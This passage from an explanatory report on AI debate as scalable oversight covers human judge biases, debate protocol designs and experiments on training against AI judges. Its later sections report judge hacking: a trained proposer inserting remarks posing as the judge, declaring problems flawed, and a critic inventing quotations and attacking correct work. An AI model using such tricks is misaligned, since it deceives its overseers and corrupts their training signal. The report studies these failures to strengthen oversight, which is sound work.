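This mathematical result concerns only the information in a transcript. It doesn't show whether a human judge would notice the pattern or be influenced by it, and a person is unlikely to notice a shift of 0.17 percentage points. The supplier example is more realistic but harder to analyse, because no formula defines a fair selection of examples.

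The authors propose that Bob, besides challenging single estimates, also check a moving window of recent rounds for errors that keep leaning in the same direction. This leaves Alice less room for a persistent bias but gives the judge more work. It limits only this way of passing on information, and the authors don't claim that it would keep other ways out of a transcript.

### Remedies for errors that judges share

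Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing some of the remedies that courts have long used against bias in human judges. Before giving a verdict, a judge could work through a checklist with separate questions about the evidence, the logic and each side's answers to the other. They have not tested this in AI debates.

Their participants' explanations suggest, though not reliably, what might go on such a list. People who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of everyone else who gave an explanation. In the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others, at 63% compared with 76%. An instruction to look for physical evidence would probably have helped people in the necklace story but not in the quarterback story.

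Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, make the case for diverse juries. A jury can help if a tactic that fools one member doesn't fool the others. Suppose each of three jurors is normally right 80% of the time, and a debater's jargon lowers this to 40% for anyone who is easily impressed by it. If the jurors decide independently and the majority rules, they are right:

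- 90% of the time if the debater uses no jargon
- 77% of the time if one juror is easily impressed
- 35% of the time if all three are.

In the last case, the jury does worse than any one of its members would alone. Experiments with panels have also found that the choice of members matters a great deal, but it is hard to know in advance which people have different weaknesses. In the detective study, self-reported experience did not predict who would resist manipulation. A debater could also use jargon to persuade one juror and a long list of reasons to persuade another.

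In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal, suggested another remedy, which changes the rules of debate instead of the judges. It assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε, of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

1. Bob chooses a rule that picks out questions on which he thinks people go wrong.
2. The rule may cover no more than a share ε of all questions.
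3. If the debate reaches a question that the rule covers, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such replacement. For example, if there are 500 equally common questions and ε is 2%, her argument must hold up no matter which ten answers are wrong. A lie that depends on one common human mistake would fail, because Bob would replace the mistaken answer. But a true claim that depends on a single answer would also fail, as it does in the other protocols that require robust arguments.

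The phrase "all questions" is also ambiguous. If it means everything that people are ordinarily asked, questions about payment time-outs are a tiny fraction of them. Bob could replace every answer about time-outs without using up his 2%, and Alice could never prove anything about them. Counting only the questions that come up in debates would prevent this, but the debaters determine what those are and may steer towards strange ones that people usually get wrong. The assumption that people are right 98% of the time might then be false.

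One possible response is to have the protocol return an answer of "uncertain" whenever a debate leads to questions too unlike the ones people normally answer well. That would be safer, but the protocol will be of little use if debates about the hard questions for which people most need AI advice always end up there.

Choosing ε is difficult for a similar reason. Nobody has an answer key for the questions people need AI to help with. For some of these questions, developers could compare ordinary judges' answers with those of a team of experts who had much more time. They could also raise ε until debates stopped producing useful answers and then lower it a little, but they would then be choosing ε for usefulness rather than safety.

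Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposed freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether it would reject the human's answer to each question. Resetting the copy each time keeps its answers consistent. But the copy would have to anticipate a lot before the debate began, and Irving left open how to avoid this.

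### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether this can work

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a write-up of the debate for the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

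Yudkowsky's claim is partly about the people who would have to do the work. A debate protocol can be sound in theory and still fail if the organisation running it guesses the value of ε, skips the check on speaking order, or hires jurors who all fall for the same tactics. These mistakes would not be obvious from the verdicts, because the judges would feel just as confident as the people who were wrong about the colonel.

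The theory behind Irving's designs gives more reason for hope. In this theory, scalable oversight speeds up reasoning that is too long for people to complete but consists of steps they can judge. People can misjudge some steps, provided that their mistakes are rare enough and the argument doesn't depend on any small group of steps. On this view, researchers can measure human bias and design around it, and better experiments and protocols could make real progress.

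Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he doesn't think there is plenty of time. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked him when would be the right time to slow AI development, he answered "Now". He says Resolution, the research organisation where he is chief scientist, is working on several approaches to the safety of superhuman AI.

His design for handling human error needs an estimate of how often people answer incorrectly when skilled debaters choose the questions. The detective study can't provide this estimate because its debaters followed a fixed plan and could not tailor their arguments to the judge.

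## Is comparing two positions easier than evaluating one answer?

In direct review, a judge decides whether a piece of work is good enough, so she needs a standard for that. In a debate, she only has to decide which of two sides is right. Comparative judgments like this often feel easier because they don't require an absolute standard. A teacher may hesitate for minutes between giving an essay 62 and 65, yet see at once that it is better than the next one in the pile. If judging a debate is like comparing two essays, debate has an advantage apart from any faults the opponent finds.

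### A scale made only of comparisons

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to measure qualities such as good handwriting, for which nobody has a ruler. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times won't always prefer the same one, so her impression of each must vary from one look to the next. On each occasion, he assumed, she prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression. His law is

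S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are her typical impressions of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much those impressions vary, and r is the correlation between them when she looks at both. x₁₂ is the share of times she prefers the first specimen, converted into standard deviations. In the simplest case, the impressions vary equally and independently, and the distance between the specimens is 1.4142 × x₁₂, in units of that variation. The specimens are about one unit apart if she prefers the first 76% of the time, and about two units apart if she prefers it 92% of the time.

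Thurstone also described two ways in which a judge's impressions of two specimens might not be independent. A judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens. Her mood would raise the mark she gave either one, but it largely cancels out when she compares them. Contrast can instead exaggerate the difference between them, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse than it would alone.

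### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Seeing two things together can also change which of their qualities people consider. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new tended to offer more. Chance could explain this second difference, but not the overall reversal. Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover.

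*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a similar experiment about hiring a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered an average salary of $26,800 if they saw the experienced one and $32,700 if they saw the one with high grades. People who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, an average of $33,200 compared with $31,200. An engineer reviewing a single piece of software could make the same kind of mistake if she judges it by its tidy comments because she doesn't know whether 400 tests is a lot.

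Comparing options sometimes corrects a clear error. Hsee (1998) found that people judging dinner sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than one with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets together, they valued the larger one more highly. In other cases, it is harder to tell which judgment is mistaken. In an experiment about settling a dispute, 75% of people who compared two settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for their neighbour to $500 each. When people considered the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable.

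Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either method, comparing options or judging one alone, is reliable. A reviewer who sees two AI-written reports side by side will easily notice that one cites 40 papers and the other 25, even if the number of citations has nothing to do with which report is right.

A more basic difficulty in applying this research to debate is that Hsee's participants compared two dictionaries, while the engineer hears two positions on one piece of software. When the defender mentions the 400 tests, the engineer doesn't know whether that is a lot unless the opponent tells her that similar software has 2,000. She could also get that figure without a debate. Hsee and colleagues argue that people can judge a number on its own once they know the average or the range. For example, people told that the average exam score is 600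 will see 610 as good and 590 as bad. A reviewer with a few reference figures may therefore get much of the benefit of a comparison without hearing a second side.

### Do people agree more when they compare?

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judge paintings in two ways. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared pairs of the same paintings, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The researchers turned each expert's scores and comparisons into separate rankings and measured how closely the experts' rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

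One reason is that people use rating scales differently. A strict expert's 3 may mean the same as a lenient expert's 4, and comparisons remove this difference. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since five experts can share a prejudice. The closest test of accuracy used three tiers of quality that experts had agreed on in discussion. Rankings from comparisons put paintings from the three tiers in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for scores. Because the tiers also came from expert opinion, this test measures consistency more than accuracy.

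Two experiments with AI judges support comparison, though less strongly than their headline figures suggest. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), rankings from comparisons matched human ratings of news items 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. But the comparisons pooled five AI judges, and pooling accounts for up to two of those points.

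*Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that an AI judge's comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than its scores. That estimate comes from pairs one step apart in quality, where the judge was right 55.1% of the time. At the same noise level, Thurstone's model predicts about 69% for pairs four steps apart, but the judge was right on only 56.2% of them. There were only 53 such pairs, so this may be chance, but a single noise figure does not describe this judge well.

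There is less evidence on time and effort, and some of it favours judging one item at a time. Zhao and colleagues collected 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 scores, about twelve comparisons per score. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each, but ranking many items by comparison can take a lot of work.

Vision researchers have long compared the two kinds of task by asking people either whether a faint signal is present or which of two intervals contains it. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, cite findings that yes-or-no answers give threshold estimates with 25–50% of the variability of forced-choice estimates, for the same number of trials. They also say that inexperienced people often find a yes-or-no answer more comfortable than a forced choice when the signal is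 weak. A debate judge who can't tell which side is right may feel the same discomfort at having to choose.

### The signal-detection argument

Signal detection theory gives a mathematical reason to expect comparisons to be more accurate. It is closely related to Thurstone's work, and Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, treat "Thurstonian modeling" as another name for it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone looking down a foggy street and trying to decide whether a person is approaching. The evidence adds up to a single number, which is usually higher when someone is there but varies from one occasion to the next.

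For a judge, that number is how true a claim seems. True claims seem truer than false ones on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The measure d' ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. If d' is 0, the judge can't tell true claims from false ones at all.

1. She judges one claim, which is equally likely to be true or false.
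2. Her best rule is to accept it if her impression is above the midpoint between the two averages.
3. Each average is d'/2 away from the midpoint, so she is right with probability Φ(d'/2). Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.
4. Now she sees two claims, exactly one of them true, and picks the one that seems truer.
5. The difference between her two impressions averages d' in favour of the true claim.
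6. Two independent impressions vary more than one does, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2. She is right with probability Φ(d'/√2).

With d' = 1, she is right 69% of the time with one claim and 76% of the time with two. With d' = 2, the figures are 84% and 92%. The pair gives her a second impression, and she no longer has to find the midpoint, which can be difficult because she needs to know how convincing true and false claims usually seem. If she sets her standard one unit too high when judging one claim with d' = 1, her accuracy falls from 69% to about 62%.

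Experiments don't consistently find the predicted gain, even with stimuli as simple as flashes of light. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 earlier experiments and ran one of their own, in which the √2 advantage did not hold. They also found little evidence that a forced choice is free of bias, such as favouring one interval. But Lesmes and colleagues found that people's thresholds matched closely across the two kinds of task, as expected if sensitivity stays the same. If the formula is unreliable when nobody is trying to persuade the observer, it can only be a rough guide to debate.

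### How a debate breaks the assumptions

The 76% depends on the two impressions being independent. For any correlation r between them, Thurstone's law turns the formula into

Φ(d' / √(2(1 − r))).

If the judge's mood or her general trust in AI affects both impressions in the same direction, r is positive and comparison helps more. With r = 0.5 and d' = 1, she would be right 84% of the time. But the two sides in a debate often contradict each other. If the defender says the payment software is safe and the opponent says it isn't, anything that makes one seem more believable may make the other seem less so by the same amount. Then r is −1 and her accuracy is 69%, the same as for one claim, because she has only one impression. Hearing both debaters improves her accuracy only if the second gives her information that she couldn't have inferred from the first.

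Persuasion breaks another assumption, that impressions depend only on the truth and on chance. Suppose rhetoric raises the apparent strength of the false side by δ, measured in the same units as d'. Her accuracy becomes

Φ((d' − δ) / √2).

The table shows the result for d' = 1 as an illustration, since nobody has measured d' or δ for people judging AI debates. The middle column assumes that a false answer judged alone comes with the same rhetoric and that the judge has moved her standard to the new midpoint.

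| Boost from rhetoric (δ) | One answer judged alone, with the same rhetoric | Choosing between two sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

She would judge a plain answer correctly 69% of the time if nobody argued for it, and debate loses its advantage over this kind of review once δ reaches about 0.29. If the answer comes with its own persuasive case, debate keeps some advantage until rhetoric cancels out the whole difference between true and false. The danger is therefore greater when debate replaces direct review of plain work than when it replaces a single AI advocate. The detective study measured the effect of one-sided rhetoric but tested neither comparison.

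Both formulas treat d' as fixed, although a good opponent could raise it. Suppose the opponent points to the line that creates the new reference number, and this doubles the engineer's d' to 2. Even with δ at 0.5, she would be right about 86% of the time. The increase in d' matters more than the √2 factor, which adds only seven points when d' is 1. A debate that helps her tell a true claim from a false one is therefore worth having even if comparing is no easier than rating.

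The last assumption is that exactly one side is right. If neither side is right in one debate out of ten, a judge who has to name a winner will be wrong in that debate. Her overall accuracy falls from 76% to about 68%, slightly below her accuracy when judging one claim alone.

### Two short answers are not a debate

The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study could take in two paintings almost at a glance. A debate judge has to read two cases that refer to each other. For example, the engineer can't understand the opponent's reply that the reference number has changed unless she remembers the earlier statements about how the bank spots duplicates. If each side makes four points and answers the other's four, she has to read sixteen statements, settle eight disagreements, and decide how much each disagreement matters.

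Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and it can affect accuracy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) summarises the theory that complex overall judgments strain working memory and lead people to rely on shortcuts. A tired engineer, for example, might side with whichever debater sounds more certain. The same paper reports that breaking a complex decision into simpler ones can improve judgment. A debate might do this by reducing a large question to one disputed line, though if it is run badly, the engineer could face all eight disagreements at once.

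The usual way to measure load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it. Researchers can also give people a second task at the same time, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. Slower responses suggest the main task is taking more of their attention.

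No study appears to have measured the load of debate and direct review on the same task, and related experiments give only hints. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people reported a higher load on a questionnaire after more complex conversations with a chatbot, and mental demand rose the most. This suggests the questionnaire can detect the strain of following a difficult exchange, but everyone in the experiment talked to a single chatbot.

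*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer, because an AI contributed counterarguments to a group's discussion. Average mental demand was 3.75 with the counterarguments and 3.44 without them, and time pressure was 3.85 versus 3.43. These differences are small relative to the standard deviation between people, which was about 1.8. Frustration among senior members was lower with the counterarguments, at 2.03 versus 2.49. Disagreeing with an AI in a group is also quite different from judging between two AIs.

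The answer probably depends on the length of the work. The engineer could read a ten-line program faster than they could follow two arguments about it, so debate would almost certainly take more effort. For the 4,000-line change, direct review strains the engineer's attention. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that auditors struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they look at is fine. A debate at least gives the engineer something specific to decide.

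A useful experiment would randomly assign engineers to judge the same set of changes through either debate or direct review, and record their accuracy, time and reported workload. It should include changes of different lengths, because one method could work better for short changes and the other for long ones, and an average could hide this. UK AISI lists a related open question about whether giving judges more time to reflect is worth getting fewer verdicts.

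### What a choice between two sides leaves out

Thurstone's scale has no natural zero, so he chose one specimen as the starting point and measured the others from it. His method can therefore rank ten pieces of handwriting without showing whether any of them is legible. Similarly, a judge can rank ten programs correctly even if all ten would charge customers twice.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods to deal with this. They used comparisons to rank the paintings, then placed the ranking on the 1–5 scale using paintings for which the experts' scores were similar. Developers could do something similar by including a program that experts consider barely acceptable. A new program that loses to it is not good enough to use, however many others it beats.

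A debate in which the judge must name a winner has the same gap. Suppose the defender says the payment software is safe, and the opponent says it will reject valid cards. Both are wrong, because the software accepts the cards but charges some of them twice. If the engineer rules for the defender, the shop will use faulty software. If she rules for the opponent, the programmers will look for a fault that doesn't exist. She would also have to name a loser if the debate were between two equally safe designs for the software.

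Letting judges declare a tie is a partial solution. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs using four labels, two of which were ties. All three chose the same label for 70 of 100 pairs, so people can use such labels fairly consistently. For oversight, the two ties should be "both acceptable" and "both wrong".

The proposer-critic debate that Elasky and colleagues tested goes further, because the judge rules on the proposer's answer instead of naming a winner. The engineer can reject the software because it charges twice, even if the critic's complaint about valid cards is mistaken. The critic may also agree with the proposer, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between two acceptable answers.

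But a judge in proposer-critic debate has to decide whether one answer is good enough, so she needs an absolute standard and loses any advantage from comparing. The critic has to make up for this by making faults easier to see, and it could well do so. In the signal-detection model, raising d' from 1 to 2 improves the judge's accuracy on a single answer from 69% to 84%, a larger gain than the seven points from comparing.

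Asking the judge for a probability also recovers some of the lost information. Suppose using faulty payment software would cost the shop three times as much as sending back sound software. Landy's account of ideal decisions implies that the engineer should send the software back whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 25%. If she puts the chance at 40% but is asked only to name a winner, she would choose the defender, because the software is more likely to be sound than faulty, and the shop would go ahead. If she reported the 40% instead, the shop would send the software back.

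This works only if the probabilities are informative. Confidence was a useful guide in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, but judges in other experiments have often been confident and wrong. The probabilities must also allow for both sides being wrong. If the engineer divides 100% between the defender and the opponent, 50% each could mean she finds both convincing or believes neither. With a third option, she could give the defender 30%, the opponent 10% and "neither" 60%.

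None of these changes helps with a problem that neither side mentions. The payment software might also write customers' full card numbers to an unprotected file. If the debate is entirely about duplicate charges, the engineer could give a correct and well-calibrated verdict without learning about the file. She could set aside time after the verdict to read a few parts of the code that neither debater mentioned, but in 4,000 lines she might easily miss the part that writes the card numbers. In direct review, she might at least come across it while looking for something else.

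## What happens when the judge's verdicts are used to train the AI?

Before developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, they can test the judge on problems with known answers. But the test measures how well she judges the answers the AI writes before training, and training changes those answers.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound programs and 10% of faulty ones, but accepts a faulty program 95% of the time if it contains the comment "checked against the bank's test system". At first, only one faulty program in 100 contains that comment, so she accepts about 11% of faulty programs overall, and her weakness barely affects the test result. But a faulty program with the comment earns a higher average reward than a sound program without it. If training continues until every faulty program has the comment, she will accept 95% of them, though she judges the same way as before. This is judge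 hacking, in which an AI learns to win verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues described the problem with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites their work as evidence that RLHF can teach models to mislead evaluators on complex tasks. Researchers have since used AI judges to follow the process step by step.

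### A judge with no critic to help

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. An AI judge read each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and its opinion set the reward. No critic took part, so this was close to direct review by an AI. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge, and the judge did not change during training.

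The table shows how the smaller model changed over 150 steps of training with four of the judges. Wang measured both columns on problems the model had not trained on. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
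| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A developer who saw only the middle column would think that training with the weakest judge had gone best.

None of the 12 combinations improved average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. For comparison, Wang also trained both models with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points with those rewards, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller model made no clear progress even with correct answers, but its accuracy didn't collapse.

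The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent and ordinary. One answer, which the largest Qwen judge accepted, was to a problem that asked for the total number of pictures three people drew. Every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang also asked whether the pace of judge hacking depends on how good the judge is or on how far ahead it is of the model it judges. One planned comparison used a 3-billion-parameter judge about six times the size of its model and a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its model. If the judge's lead mattered most, the smaller judge should have resisted hacking for at least as long. But after only about 26 steps, it accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The larger judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

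This result supports the explanation based on judge quality. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also tended to be less badly fooled by the end. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, whereas people who oversee very capable AI will be less capable than the AI they judge.

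Wang tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how long three more judges would stay reliable, but the result was inconclusive. Size was a poor guide, since three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different model families, ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first.

### Honesty has to pay better than deception

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training, as long as true answers earn more than false ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring this directly. Their agent score difference is

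log p(true) − log p(false).

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the AI's answer when that answer is true, and p(false) is the probability she gives to it when it is false. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. This judge thinks the AI's false answer is more likely right than wrong, but the AI still does better by arguing for the true one.

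The score also avoids the dispute over the baseline, because it doesn't depend on how often the AI chooses to lie. A judge who believes everything she is told gets a difference of zero even if the AI is usually right, because both probabilities are 1.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared several methods on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged while stronger models argued for answers the researchers assigned. The researchers used a version of the score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities. The table converts their results into percentage points.

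| Method | How much more the judge believed the true answer |
|---|---|
| Debate | 68–71 points |
| Judge answers alone, and the AI earns more if it agrees | 62 points |
| Judge reads one AI's argument | 61 points |
| Judge questions one AI (consultancy) | 14–18 points |

When the judge read a single AI's argument, the incentive for honesty was no stronger than when the judge relied on its own opinion, and questioning the AI removed most of that incentive. Debate added about 7 to 9 points to what the judge could do alone. This small demonstration used one AI judge and did not involve training any models.

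These are also averages, and the AI can learn to exploit the exceptions during training. If lying fails on 99 problems but always works on the hundredth, the average will look good even as the AI learns to lie about that kind of problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work also examine the worst cases.

### What models learn from winning debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave an early sign that an opponent changes what a model learns. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. They trained another copy as a consultant, which tried to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to match human verdicts.

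Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training had no clear effect. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), which seem to have learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

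Rebuttals added little to the judges' accuracy. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time in debate, 75% in double consultancy, where neither side answers the other, and 68% when they heard a single consultant. The models had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

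### Training a proposer and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI gives the verdicts instead of a person.) They used competition mathematics problems because these have an answer key, which they kept out of the debate training and used only to measure the results.

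The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight separate times.
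4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. The researchers also trained a model using rewards based on the answer key, to estimate the best result they could expect.

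| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is that, after the peak, accuracy fell without a critic even as the rewards kept rising, but stayed near its peak with one.

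The table also favors the baseline, because the researchers used the answer key to find the peak of each run. Developers without an answer key would see only the rising rewards and might train well past the peak, though the stopping point matters much less with debate.

To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. The coefficient is

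(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of them and rejects 24 of the 30 wrong ones decides correctly 87% of the time, and its coefficient is 0.69. If it later accepts nearly every answer (69 right and 27 wrong), it still decides correctly 72% of the time, but its coefficient drops to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

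### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks to its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

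Kenton and colleagues suggest that training finds such tricks so easily because a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. This would explain why rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key.

When the proposer trained against a critic, it did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Debate training was slower, partly because only half of each batch of examples trained the proposer.

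The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Training then fooled it sooner. Letting the proposer answer the critique made up for much of this, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from this extra turn, just as rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. (Weakening a judge also widens the gap between it and the model, so this result doesn't settle Wang's question about which of the two matters.)

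In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. This is encouraging, but an instruction is easier to override than a goal a model has acquired in training.

### The critic can fool the judge too

In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in an accompanying blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers got good results only after they limited critiques to 50–150 words. They now think that a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

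A word limit is crude. The critic could explain the double charge in the payment software in 150 words, but it might need more to explain a fault that depends on how five files work together. A judge that long critiques couldn't fool would be better, but developers don't know how to build one.

The critic did not become honest even with the limit. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward when the proposer won, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. In front of the weakened judge, it invented quotations.

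Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some of this. They think the critic should attack the solution as hard as it can, even if it has to lie, because developers keep only the proposer's answer. This makes sense if the critic is only a tool for improving the proposer. But in their experiment, one model played both roles, so the model that developers would keep had also been trained as the critic. The study did not test whether the critic's behaviour carries over to the model's other work.

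Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and saw much more hacking by the critic. Its debaters came from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker of its two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, and with the weaker judge it rose further in debate than without a critic. But in the four-turn version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotional language whether or not the solution had a fault. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

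The agent score difference helps to explain why the proposer improved while its judge got worse. If the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it misjudges 90% of the right ones, but a right solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic persuaded the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often.

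Kenton and colleagues think the results differed because the other team used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. They suspect this led the team to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Their own experiment used more capable models and harder problems, so the models still had something to learn in both roles.

The limit on critiques may matter just as much, since Google DeepMind's own critic also took over when its critiques had no length limit. The other team blamed its rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and had the last word. But Google DeepMind's main version had both features, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. The other team's published results also come from a single run of each setting, so chance may have played a part.

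### Would a fixed critic be enough?

Instead of training the critic, developers could give the judge a fixed AI helper, which would be assisted review. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. A fixed critic would have weaknesses, and the proposer could learn to exploit them along with the judge's.

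A small test on ten programming problems suggests the opposite. The researchers picked the solution the judge rated highest from up to 20 candidates, rather than training a model. This made the solutions less accurate, but adding a critic removed the effect. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no statistically significant improvement. Picking the best of 20 applies much weaker pressure than training, so a fixed critic that passes this test might still fail under training.

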